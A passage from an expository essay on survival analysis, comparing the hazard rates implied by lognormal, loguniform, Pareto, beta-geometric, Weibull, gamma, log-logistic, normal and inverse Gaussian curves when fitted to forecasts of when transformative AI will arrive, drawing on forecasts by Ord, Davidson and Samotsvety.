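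Ord's stated chances can help choose between the curves without any fitting. They imply an average hazard of 0.035 per year for the first 3 years, 0.059 for years 3 to 5, 0.067 for years 5 to 12, and 0.018 for the rest of the century. If his hazard rises to a single peak and then falls, the peak must come after year 3, since otherwise the average would be higher for years 3 to 5 than for years 5 to 12. That is evidence against the compromise and for the narrowest curve. It is weak evidence, because the two averages are equal if "about 1 in 5" means 21%, and their order reverses if it means 22%.

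One way to keep all four points is to join two lognormals at the median, with σ at 1.08 before 2038 and 1.65 after it. The combined curve matches every stated chance to within about a percentage point, and its hazard peaks in 2032. But at the join the hazard suddenly drops by a third, from 0.061 to 0.040 per year, and nothing about 2038 justifies that. A smooth curve through the same points would need a longer tail than the lognormal's, so the 2025 paper's modified lognormal, which has a shorter tail, would make Ord's fit worse.

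Kokotajlo's forecast has the same problem. Counting from January 2026, his median is 4.9 years away and his 90% date is at least 24 years away, which requires σ to be at least 1.24. The density of a lognormal that wide would peak by early 2027 and its hazard by mid-2027, but the density of his forecast peaks in 2028 and its hazard around 2029 and 2030. Although the two forecasters have very different medians, both put more probability in the distant future than a lognormal consistent with their views of the next few years allows.

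The early end of the curve is also questionable, because a hazard that starts at zero makes arrival in the next few days practically impossible, and Ord doesn't quite believe that. On 2 July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) that his median was still 2038. That is consistent with the compromise curve, whose median would move by only about a month after four months without an arrival. But he also said that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and couldn't really rule out that it had already happened behind closed doors, though he thought that unlikely.

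Counting from March, the three lognormals give 1.3%, 3.5% and 5.9% for those nine months, in order of increasing σ. All three are compatible with "can't rule out", but his remark about closed doors is harder to fit. If transformative AI might already exist in secret, the chance that it comes to light tomorrow is above zero, and a lognormal that starts on the day of the forecast can't represent that.

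## The loguniform and other curves whose hazard starts high and falls

A lognormal measured from the day of the forecast always starts with a hazard of zero, so a forecaster who thinks arrival is most likely in the next few years, and less likely in each later year, needs a different curve. The simplest candidate is the loguniform, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time.

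A loguniform has an earliest wait a and a latest wait b, and it gives the same probability to every doubling of the wait between them. Its cumulative probability is therefore a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

F(t) = ln(t/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of F gives the density, f(t) = 1/(t ln(b/a)), and the survival function is S(t) = ln(b/t)/ln(b/a). In the ratio of the two, ln(b/a) cancels:

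h(t) = 1 / (t ln(b/t))

The earliest wait doesn't appear in the formula. It decides when the hazard begins, and from then on only b matters.

The example forecast rises from 50% at 10 years to 90% at 40 years. The wait doubles twice over that span, so each doubling adds 20 percentage points and the full range from a to b spans five doublings. Counting two and a half doublings back from year 10 gives a = 1.8 years, and two and a half forward gives b = 57 years. On this curve, AI has no chance of arriving before July 2028, a 13% chance of arriving in the year after that, and no chance of arriving after May 2083.

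| Years waited | Chance of arrival in the next year, as seen from October 2026 | The same, given none so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 40 | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 16.0% |

### Where the loguniform hazard turns

Since the middle column falls all the way down, it is tempting to describe the loguniform as a forecast in which each year without AI makes the next year less promising. The right-hand column shows that this is true for only part of the range. The growth rate of any hazard is f′/f + h, and here f′/f is −1/t, so the hazard rises as soon as it exceeds 1/t. That happens when ln(b/t) drops below 1, which means after

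t = b/e

The hazard of a loguniform distribution with upper limit b reaches its lowest value, e/b, at t = b/e. It then rises without limit as t approaches b, because all the remaining probability has to fall before b.

In the example forecast, the hazard stops falling and starts to rise 20.8 years after the forecast was made, in the summer of 2047, when it is 0.048 per year. The forecaster gives a 29% chance of no arrival by then. If there were still no arrival by year 55, her forecast would imply a 64% chance of arrival in the following year.

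Under the loguniform, the chance of arrival per doubling rises with each doubling that passes without one. With five doublings left, the chance of arrival during the next is 1 in 5. It then goes to 1 in 4, 1 in 3, 1 in 2 and finally certainty. The annual chance falls at first only because each doubling takes twice as many years as the one before.

Few forecasters believe that arrival is certain by any particular date. They can keep back a probability r for arrival after b or never, and spread the other 1 − r over the range. The line is then less steep. The hazard before b is the same as that of a loguniform whose line continues at this lower slope until it reaches 100%, at a later date B given by

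ln(B/a) = ln(b/a) / (1 − r)

This hazard falls until B/e. It falls all the way to b only if B is at least e times b, which requires

r ≥ 1 / (1 + ln(b/a))

When b is 32 times a, as in the example forecast, r must be at least 22% for the hazard to keep falling until b. A forecaster whose line stops at her 90% date has only 10% left, so b would have to be more than 8,100 times a. If her 90% date is 40 years away, a would have to be less than two days. So in practice, if a forecast is straight in log time up to its 90% date, its hazard starts to rise before that date.

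Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving uses a loguniform with some probability kept back, but over computing power instead of time. Its range spans 20 orders of magnitude, from the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks to an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Davidson keeps 20% for AI that needs more than that, which leaves 4% for each tenfold increase. If all the earlier increases have failed to produce AI, the last has a 17% chance of doing so. But the hazard per unit of computation falls throughout the range, because 20% is well above the 2% that the formula requires for a range this wide.

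Davidson recommends the loguniform only to people who have a reason to expect arrival by some end point, b. Without such a reason, the choice of b is arbitrary, and so is the hazard, which at any given time depends only on b.

### A forecast that looked loguniform

The forecasting group Samotsvety gave cumulative probabilities that come close to a straight line when plotted against the log of time. In January 2023, eight of its forecasters estimated when an AI would be able to pass for a knowledgeable human with judges who were trying hard to expose it. Samotsvety (2023) published averages of 10% by 2026, 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 and 90% by 2164.

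In the comments on the forum version, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere's *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (2023), a reader called EdoArad plotted the estimates against the logarithm of the number of years since 2022. The plot looked linear, and EdoArad fitted the line

P(arrival by year y) = ½ log₁₀(y − 2022) − 0.15

This gives 30% for 2030, 57% for 2050 and 80% for 2100, and is within 7 percentage points of all six averages. As EdoArad pointed out, the relation can't be linear, because a probability can't exceed 1.

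Taken literally, the line is a loguniform that runs from 2024 to 2221, with its lowest hazard in 2095. It fits poorly in the tail. The group's averages imply a mean hazard that falls from 1.3% per year between 2050 and 2100 to 1.0% between 2100 and 2164, while the line's rises slightly, from 1.5% to 1.6%. The group's tail is even longer than these averages suggest, because the average of 2164 leaves out two of the eight forecasters. They gave no 90% date because they put the chance that such an AI is ever built at between 80% and 90%.

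Another commenter, David Atkinson, fitted a gamma distribution to each forecaster's answers and combined the curves. The combined curve reaches 90% in 2104, sixty years before the average of the 90% dates the forecasters gave. The forecasts are now old enough that their 10% date is this year.

### The Pareto and its shifted form

A hazard that falls for good needs a distribution with no latest date. The Pareto has a minimum wait m and a parameter α that sets how thin the tail is:

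S(t) = (m/t)^α

The cumulative hazard is α ln(t/m), and its slope is the hazard:

h(t) = α/t

Under a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, the chance of arrival before the wait doubles is 1 − 2^(−α), however long the wait has already been. Under a lognormal, that chance rises as the wait gets longer.

If t is counted from the day of the forecast, a Pareto distribution needs a minimum wait, m, because its hazard, α/t, is infinite at t = 0. Fitted to the example forecast, it has α = 1.16 and m = 5.5 years, which gives the strange result that AI can't arrive before spring 2032 and the hazard then jumps overnight from zero to 0.21 per year. With a smaller m, the curve would no longer pass through both points.

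One solution is to let m stand for time that has already passed. According to Coefficient Giving, Fallenstein (2013) did this in a forecast of AGI, setting m to the number of years for which researchers had already tried and failed. If c is that number and t counts from today, the curve becomes a shifted Pareto:

S(t) = (c / (t + c))^α

h(t) = α / (t + c)

The hazard now starts at α/c, which is finite, and falls slowly if c is large.

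The shifted Pareto fits the example forecast exactly when α = 4.57 and c = 61 years. The hazard is 0.075 per year in October 2026, 0.064 after 10 years and 0.045 after 40. The chance of arrival in the first year is 7.2%. The curve is the same as an ordinary Pareto counted from October 1965, which is why the curves counted from 1956 in the section on start dates came close to the example forecast but could not match it exactly.

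The number c doesn't have to come from history. If the forecaster thinks the hazard is a constant λ but doesn't know its value, she can represent her uncertainty with a gamma distribution of shape α and rate c. Averaging exp(−λt) over that distribution gives the same formula, (c/(t + c))^α. For the example forecast, the distribution of λ has a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.035. The hazard she expects falls because each year without an arrival makes higher values of λ less likely.

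Forecasts with longer tails need a smaller α. For Toby Ord's forecast, a shifted Pareto with α = 1 and c = 12 matches the median and gives 89% by the date he puts at 90%. But its hazard is highest on the first day, so it gives 20% by year 3 and 29% by year 5, which is well above his stated chances and almost the same as the widest lognormal.

### As long again as it has lasted

The Pareto with α = 1 gives the well-known rule of thumb that a thing can be expected to last as long again as it already has. If it has lasted Y years, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is Y/(Y + t), so the median remaining time is Y years and the current hazard is 1/Y per year.

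Counting from 1956, AI research has gone 70 years without producing transformative AI. The rule therefore gives a hazard of 1/70, or 1.4% per year, in 2026, with a median arrival in 2096. The 90% date is 630 years after 2026, and the average wait is infinite.

Davidson regards this reasoning as suspect. He gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. The rule implies a 92% chance that the building will be gone within a year, which is absurd because we know that most buildings last for decades. The rule uses only the elapsed time as evidence, which is a reasonable approximation only when something has lasted so much longer than anyone expected that its age outweighs people's initial beliefs.

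He also doubts that α should be 1 and thinks 0.5 is plausible. With that value, he writes, one should expect the thing to go on "for about another 2Y years", which is the reciprocal of the hazard, 0.5/Y. The median further wait is longer, 3Y, because the hazard keeps falling during the wait. For AI in 2026, α = 0.5 gives a hazard of 0.7% per year and a median 210 years away.

### Laplace's rule

The rule of thumb is closely related to one that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Three sunrises shouldn't make anyone certain of a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed. Laplace assumed that the sun rises each day with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of this probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. Under these assumptions,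 the chance of another sunrise after N sunrises is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the formula with imaginary observations. Anyone who knows that both success and failure are possible can act as though they had already seen one of each. The chance of success is then the share of successes among all trials, real and imaginary. After N years of AI research without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + 2).

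Davidson began his report with this calculation. With 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, and the chance will be 1/72 for 2027 and 12% by the end of 2036.

The same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on how long a trial lasts. Davidson found that two-year trials lower the ten-year figure to 83%, while one-month trials raise it to 99%. Trial length matters much less now. For 2027, trials of a day, a month or a year all give 1.4%, because 70 years of failure far outweigh the two imaginary observations. The 50% starting chance is a more lasting problem, since it leaves the hazard too high today.

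### Davidson's version

Davidson kept Laplace's unknown probability p but replaced the assumption that all its values are equally likely. He used a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The average value of p is α/(α + β), which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. A failed trial has probability 1 − p, so n failures multiply the density by (1 − p)^n. The result is another beta distribution with β + n in place of β. After n failures, therefore, the next trial succeeds with probability

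α / (α + β + n)

Laplace's rule is the case α = β = 1. Davidson calls α the number of virtual successes and β the number of virtual failures, and statisticians call the resulting distribution of the time to the first success beta-geometric. Its hazard has the same form as the shifted Pareto's, with n as the time waited and α + β as c. As α grows with the first-trial probability held fixed, the forecaster learns less from each failure, and in the limit the hazard is constant.

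In his calendar-year case, each year is one trial, the count starts in 1956, and α is 1. He chose the first-trial probability by looking at other kinds of achievement. Among 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, the median time to success was 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all of the arguments for it fairly weak.

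If the first-trial probability is 1/300, β is 299. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/364, or 0.27%. With α = 1, the chance of m more failures after the first n is (β + n)/(β + n + m), because the other terms cancel when the yearly chances are multiplied. For the 16 years to the end of 2036 this is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI. This and the other figures in the third column below match Davidson's. The last two columns bring the calculation forward to the end of 2026, assuming no AGI before then.

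| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 | By end of 2036, from the start of 2021 | Chance in 2027 | By end of 2036, from the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.61% | 8.9% | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Epoch AI gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, but 4% is the calculation's result, the chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as the first-trial probability would give a 15% chance by 2036.

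Decades of failure have barely lowered these hazards. In the central case the annual chance was 1/300 in 1957 and will be 1/370 in 2027, a fall of less than a fifth in 70 years. Under Laplace's rule it falls from 1/2 to 1/72 over the same period. The long record of failure is evidence against a high hazard, but it can't justify a very low one. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 1 in 1,000 chance next year must have thought it nearly that unlikely in 1956. For the same reason, the start date makes a large difference only when the first-trial probability is high. Starting the count in 2000 raises Laplace's 20% to 43%, but the central 4.2% only to 4.8%.

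The choice of α also affects how quickly the hazard falls. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures lower the annual chance to 1/600 if α is 0.1, to 1/150 if α is 1, and to 1/105 if α is 10. Davidson thought the first drop too large, since fifty failures are no great surprise when each trial has a 1 in 100 chance. He thought the last too small, and preferred values of α from 0.5 to 1. His curves differ most from the example forecast in this parameter, since the forecast has α = 4.57. When α is 1, the 90% date is always nine times as far away as the median, compared with four times in the example forecast. To reach 90% by year 40 with α = 1, the forecaster would need a median of less than five years.

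Davidson's overall estimate of 8% by 2036 is higher than his calendar-year figure, mainly because he also counted trials by the growth of research effort and computing power. In 2021 he calculated that this estimate would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which averages 0.4% per year over the remaining eleven years.

### Are years really repeated trials?

The beta-geometric hazard is highest in the first year, but AGI would build on many earlier advances, so it was far less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1987. Davidson accepts this point and offers several replies.

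One answer is to start counting trials later, in 1966, if AGI had no chance of arriving during the first ten years of research. He admits this is only a partial answer, because the chance would have risen gradually from zero instead of jumping.

A better reply is to assume that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own beta-geometric curve, and that progress on one gives no evidence about the others. The hazard then starts near zero, rises, and later falls. Davidson set the first-trial probabilities so that every version gave about a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years. The chance by 2036, given none by 2020, was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. After about 35 years, the annual chances in the different versions were within a factor of two of each other.

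That is reassuring about the level of the hazard and much less so about its direction. With two achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the hazard t years after 1956 is very nearly

h(t) = 2t / [(c + t)(c + 2t)], with c = 100

The hazard on Davidson's one-achievement curve has been falling since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. On his two-achievement curve it has been rising since then, and it peaks after c/√2 years, or about 71, in 2027. The curves give hazards of 0.27% and 0.34% for that year, and we cannot tell from the record of failure which curve is right.

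The agreement also depends on not knowing how much remains to be done. After 64 years of failure, a model with many requirements allows for the possibility that only one is left. Davidson also considers a forecaster who knows how many are left and applies Laplace's rule to each. One remaining requirement gives the familiar 20% chance by 2036, two give 4%, and three give 0.8%. He considers it aggressive to assume that the requirements are independent, since quickly solving 997 parts of a problem should make the last three look easier.

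His most general reply is that forecasters can do without the trials. A forecaster can treat the beta-geometric curve as a direct statement of how long she thinks AGI will take, then ask whether another reasonable curve with the same inputs would give a very different answer. He expects the probability of AGI by 2036 to change by less than a factor of two, though he calls his argument inconclusive.

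Another worry is that the method would give a respectable probability to almost anything, including the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would differ, because people searched for the stone for centuries, no serious scientific field is looking for it now, and a forecaster should put much more weight on its being impossible. This answer avoids absurd results by relying on the choice of inputs, above all the first-trial probability.

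The case for a hazard that eventually falls rests on a thought experiment by Davidson rather than on the trials. He asks what a forecaster who began with a chance of 1/300 per year should believe after 10,000 years of sustained, unsuccessful effort. With a constant hazard she would still say 1/300, which he finds unreasonable. With his central inputs she would say 1/10,300. The thought experiment supports a falling hazard in the very long run, but it doesn't show that the fall has begun by 2026.

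## Weibull, gamma, log-logistic and normal curves

Pareto and beta-geometric hazards fall whatever dates the forecaster gives, but a Weibull or gamma hazard can rise or fall depending on those dates.

### The Weibull

The Weibull's cumulative hazard is (t/λ)^k, and its slope is the hazard:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

The hazard of a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k always rises if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1 (the exponential case) and always falls if k is below 1. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1).

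For the example forecast, k is 0.87 and λ is 15.3 years, so the hazard falls by 9% each time the elapsed time doubles. It is 0.082 per year after one year, 0.060 after ten and 0.050 after forty. The hazard is infinite at the start, but it falls so quickly that the chance of arrival on the first day is only about 1 in 1,750.

One reason to choose a Weibull is that when many teams work independently, the time of the first success approximately follows a Weibull distribution. If each team must complete three steps in sequence, its chance of having finished grows at first with the cube of time, so k is 3 and the hazard for the first success grows with the square of time. This argument supports a k below 1 only if each team's hazard is infinite at the start, which is hard to believe.

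A Weibull with k below 1 is easier to defend as a reflection of the forecaster's uncertainty. Like the shifted Pareto, it is a weighted average of exponentials, so it suits a forecaster who thinks the hazard is constant but is unsure of its size.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Survival analysis applies to these measurements if task length takes the place of time. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton then fitted Weibull curves and found k near 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

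*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same curve, so a k below 1 doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. The objection matters less for a timeline forecast. The forecaster should use the falling hazard whether it falls because the world changes or because she learns which constant rate is right.

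### When the 90% date is more than 3.32 times as far away as the median

There is a quick way to tell whether a Weibull or gamma fitted to a forecast will have a rising or a falling hazard. If a hazard falls throughout, its average since the start, H(t)/t, falls too. The average is ln 2 / t₅₀ up to the median and ln 10 / t₉₀ up to the 90% date. The later average is lower when

t₉₀ / t₅₀ > ln 10 / ln 2 = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32

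The ratio t₉₀/t₅₀ is above 3.32 if a curve's hazard only falls and below 3.32 if it only rises. Weibull and gamma hazards never change direction, so the ratio is enough to tell whether they rise or fall. For the Weibull, it also gives the shape parameter, k = ln 3.32 / ln(t₉₀/t₅₀). Ord's 2025 post uses the exponential's fixed quantile ratios to calculate that, under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time.

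| Forecast | Years to the median | Years to the 90% date | Ratio | Weibull k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's conference group, from 2012 | 36 | 68 | 1.9 | 1.89 |
| AI Impacts, 2023, tasks, fixed probabilities | 20 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.31 |
| Example forecast | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| Samotsvety, from January 2023 | 18 | 141 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| Toby Ord, from March 2026 | 12 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.57 |

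The Weibull matches the AI Impacts row well. It puts the 10% date 4.7 years away, close to the survey's median answer of 5, whereas a lognormal through the same two points would put it 8 years away. The Weibull matches Ord's row poorly, giving a 27% chance of arrival within 3 years compared with his 10%.

If a hazard changes direction, the ratio shows only whether the average hazard is lower between the median and the 90% date than before the median. The lognormal fitted to the example forecast has a ratio of 4, but its hazard rises for the first five years.

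### The gamma

A gamma distribution with shape α and scale θ has a density proportional to t^(α−1) exp(−t/θ). If α is a whole number, it describes the wait for α steps that happen one after another, each taking an exponentially distributed time with mean θ. For two steps the hazard is

h(t) = t / [θ(θ + t)]

which starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ. The same happens with any larger number of steps. AI can arrive in the next moment only if exactly one step remains, so the hazard is 1/θ times the probability that the work has reached its last step, given that it isn't finished. At the start that probability is zero. After a very long wait it is close to 1.

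A commenter in a 2011 online discussion of AI timelines used this model with five breakthroughs averaging ten years each, counted from 2000. The hazard is 0.2% per year in 2011, 4% in 2050 and 6.5% in 2100, and never exceeds 10%.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive a gamma from a model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and each improvement makes the next come sooner. For one distribution of improvement sizes, the time until the explosion follows a gamma exactly, with a shape above 1. If every improvement instead doubles capability and the first is expected to take 4.5 months, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. In both cases the hazard rises from zero and levels off at the rate of the first improvement, which on average takes the longest to arrive. With doublings,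 that rate is 0.22 per month. Li and colleagues say their numbers illustrate the model and do not forecast AI development.

Forecasts based on waiting for a series of steps are fairly narrow. The 90% date is 3.32 times as far away as the median with one step, 2.3 times with two and 1.7 times with five. Giving the steps different average lengths can't raise the ratio above 3.32, because the hazard of their total still never falls. A forecaster whose ratio is 4 or 8 must therefore be unsure how many steps remain or how long they take on average.

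The gamma fitted to the example forecast has a shape of 0.77 and a scale θ of 21 years. Because the shape isn't a whole number, it can't be a number of steps. When the shape is below 1, the hazard starts at infinity and falls toward 1/θ, here 0.047 per year. Like the falling Weibull, this gamma is a weighted average of exponentials, but it includes only those with hazards of at least 1/θ. If the average represents the forecaster's uncertainty about a constant hazard, she must be certain that the true rate is at least 4.7% per year, which her two dates don't imply. Her gamma and Weibull hazards stay within about 4% of each other from year 1 to year 40, so the difference matters only for long waits.

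In *Log-Location-Scale-Log-Concave Distributions for Survival and Reliability Analysis*, Jones and Noufaily describe the generalized gamma, the three-parameter family that Adamczewski tried fitting to the survey answers. It includes the Weibull and gamma curves, and its hazard can also rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### The log-logistic

Under the log-logistic, the odds that AI has arrived by time t are (t/m)^β, where m is the median wait. In the example forecast, the 90% date is four times as far away as the median. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, so 4^β = 9 and β = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Doubling t triples the odds, which gives a 25% chance by year 5 and 75% by year 20.

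The hazard is

h(t) = (β/m)(t/m)^(β−1) / [1 + (t/m)^β]

and this simplifies to βF(t)/t. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

t h′(t) / h(t) = βS(t) − 1

If β is 1 or less, the right side is never positive and the hazard falls from the start. If β is above 1, the hazard rises until S(t) = 1/β and then falls. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, so β is above 1 whenever the 90% date is less than 9 times as far away as the median.

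Under the log-logistic, the example forecast's hazard peaks after 7.1 years at 0.082 per year, two years later than under the lognormal and at almost the same height. Late in the forecast, F is close to 1, so the hazard is close to β/t and the chance of arrival before the wait doubles approaches two thirds. Under the lognormal, that chance keeps rising towards 1. Ord's forecast, with a ratio of 8.3, barely has a peak, about six months after the forecast date.

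In the discussion thread *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI*, one commenter calls the lognormal a good first guess but says both its tails are too small, and suggests the log-logistic as an alternative. The difference is modest for the example forecast. The lognormal gives a 1.7% probability of arrival in the first year and a 1.7% probability of a wait of more than a century, while the log-logistic gives 2.5% for each.

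The gap between the log-logistic and the Weibull is much larger. The Weibull reaches a 1% chance after four weeks and 99% after 89 years, while the log-logistic reaches them after six and a half months and 182 years. Ord found the same problem in the data on AI agents. The log-logistic fits that data slightly better, but the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is twenty times longer under the log-logistic than under the Weibull. He slightly preferred the Weibull there because he found it more plausible before seeing any data. The example forecaster is better placed to choose between the curves, since she can ask herself whether she gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within four weeks.

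### The normal

Someone who says "2040, give or take ten years" may have a normal distribution in mind. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, its hazard is

h(t) = R(z)/σ, where z = (t − μ)/σ

The normal's hazard uses R, the inverse Mills ratio from the lognormal's formula, but without the division by t that eventually pulls the lognormal's hazard down. Since R always increases, the normal's hazard rises forever and approaches (t − μ)/σ² in the far future. Jones and Noufaily give the general rule that a density whose logarithm is concave has a rising hazard. The normal density meets this condition because its logarithm is a downward parabola.

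A normal suits a project with many small, independent delays that add up, such as a large building whose design is finished. It doesn't suit forecasts with long tails. A normal with its median in year 10 and its 90% date in year 40 puts 33% of its probability before the day of the forecast. Removing that part doubles the median to 20 years. No other choice of μ and σ matches both dates after the removal, because a normal's hazard always rises, and a rising hazard can't put the 90% date at four times the median.

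In the same thread, one commenter thought that people typically assume a normal distribution centred on 2040. They objected that the curve should climb faster, because the risk is proportional to available computing power, which grows exponentially. A hazard that grows exponentially, h(t) = α exp(βt), gives the Gompertz distribution, which the university lecture notes *Survival Models (MATH3085/6143)* (2025) recommend for human lifetimes from middle age onwards. Another commenter replied that nobody knows the growth rate well enough, so the forecast should average over many such curves, which would make it much wider.

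### When should a long wait shake confidence?

A rising hazard has a drawback for someone who isn't sure that AI is possible. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (November 2011), a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, considered the chance of an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability, within the next ten years. The user expected that chance to grow as technology improved, and asked whether it would ever start to shrink if no takeoff happened.

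Another user compared the problem to searching a desk for a letter that may not be there. Each empty drawer makes it a little less likely that the letter is in the desk, but more likely that, if it is, it is in the next drawer. The user started with a 90% chance that AI is possible and tried several distributions for its date. Two were normal distributions with a mean of 2050. One had a standard deviation of 10 years, and the other had a standard deviation of 17 years, chosen to match a survey whose median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2028.

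A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, and each year without AI multiplies those odds by that year's survival ratio. The odds at time t are therefore 9S(t), and

ln(odds) = ln 9 − H(t)

The log odds fall each year by exactly that year's hazard. The last column below gives the date when S(t) reaches 1/9 and confidence drops to 50%.

| Distribution of the date, if AI is possible | Chance it is possible, if none by 2050 | By 2070 | By 2099 | Confidence reaches 50% |
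|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential from 2000, mean 50 years | 77% | 69% | 55% | 2110 |
| Uniform, 2000 to 2100 | 82% | 73% | 8% | 2089 |
| Five steps from 2000, mean 50 years | 80% | 61% | 22% | 2078 |
| Normal, standard deviation 17 years | 82% | 52% | 1.7% | 2071 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 years | 82% | 17% | 0.0004% | 2062 |

The five curves give nearly the same confidence in 2050 but very different confidence in 2070. The narrower normal's hazard rises from 0.08 per year in 2050 to 0.24 in 2070, so someone who believes that curve loses confidence quickly. The exponential's hazard stays at 0.02 per year, and someone who believes it is still slightly more confident than not in 2099.

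The user's figures concern a slightly different question from the original one, since the chance that AI is possible falls from the first year onwards, while the chance that it arrives within ten years rises at first. Under the wider normal, the ten-year chance is 3% in 2011, peaks at 41% around 2060 and falls to 20% by 2080. The peak comes about ten years after the median date, and occurs only because the forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI is impossible. Without that 10%, the ten-year chance under a normal distribution would rise every year.

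A commenter in the same discussion proposed using the hazard rate to measure "how much danger should we feel" at different times, assuming that AI will come eventually. They suggested an exponential distribution for someone who has no reason to expect one time over another, and a gamma distribution for someone who thinks the danger is low now but will rise and level off.

### Progress towards a threshold

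The curves so far describe how long the wait is but not what happens during it. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, argue that a process usually leads up to an event, and that imagining this process, even speculatively, helps to explain the hazard's shape. In their main example, a quantity drifts towards a threshold with random fluctuations, and the event happens when it first reaches the threshold.

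If the starting distance is c, the drift towards the threshold is μ per year and the noise has variance σ² per year, the waiting time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is c/μ. Its hazard starts at zero, rises to one peak, and then falls to a positive constant:

h(t) → (μ/σ)² / 2

Aalen and Gjessing show that, among processes that haven't yet reached the threshold, the distribution of distances to it approaches a fixed shape. The hazard settles because the same fraction of the remaining processes then reaches the threshold each year. This final rate is proportional to the square of the drift, so doubling the drift makes it four times as high.

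The starting distance determines how much of the rise and fall is visible. The hazard rises for practically the whole forecast if the process starts far away, and seems only to fall if it starts close. Aalen and Gjessing plot the hazard with μ and σ both set to 1, and their curves show an early spike at a distance of 0.2, a clear rise and fall at 1, and a long rise at 3.

On that scale the example forecast starts at a distance of 0.64. The inverse Gaussian through its two points has a mean wait of 17 years. Its hazard peaks at 0.089 per year after 4.8 years, falls to 0.042 by year 40 and eventually approaches 0.018. The chance of arrival in the first year is less than 0.2%, compared with 1.7% under the lognormal, because the noise rarely carries the process the whole distance that quickly. The curve therefore suits a forecaster who expects gradual progress with setbacks, but not one who thinks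 a sudden breakthrough is possible.

Aalen and Gjessing also get the gamma from this process by making the starting distance uncertain in a particular way. The hazard falls if the process probably starts closer to the threshold than processes that have gone a long time without reaching it, and rises if it probably starts farther away. So a forecaster could choose a gamma with a falling hazard because she believes that AI is probably close, and that if it doesn't arrive soon, setbacks have probably pushed it away. She doesn't have to believe in a constant hazard of unknown size.

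We therefore can't infer a hazard's cause from its shape. Aalen and Gjessing use the example of Norwegian divorce rates, which rise during the first years of marriage and then decline somewhat. Some people attribute this to a crisis that most marriages face after a few years, and others to fragile marriages ending first. A threshold process with the same starting distance and drift for every couple would also produce this pattern.

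The basic model gives every process the same known drift. When Aalen and Gjessing let the drift vary, with some processes drifting away from the threshold, the late hazard falls towards zero as 1/t² instead of settling at a positive constant. The total hazard is then finite, so some processes never reach the threshold.

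## The chance that it never arrives, and forecasters who disagree

If the total hazard is finite, as in Aalen and Gjessing's last model, the survival probability levels off above zero. A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of never arriving has a total hazard of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, over all future time. Lognormal, Weibull, gamma and Pareto distributions all have an infinite total hazard, so anyone who uses one unaltered treats AI's eventual arrival as certain.

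She might doubt that for several reasons. The technology could be impossible, governments could ban it for good, a catastrophe could end the research first, or machines could match human abilities without changing the world much. Whatever her reasons, she can express her doubt as a single number, the never-probability π.

### Adding the never-probability

Let S(t), f(t) and h(t) describe the wait in futures where AI does arrive, and let an asterisk mark the overall forecast. AI has not arrived by time t either because it never will or because it will come later, so

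S\*(t) = π + (1 − π) S(t)

Only the futures with an arrival contribute to the density, which is (1 − π) f(t). Dividing it by S\*(t) gives

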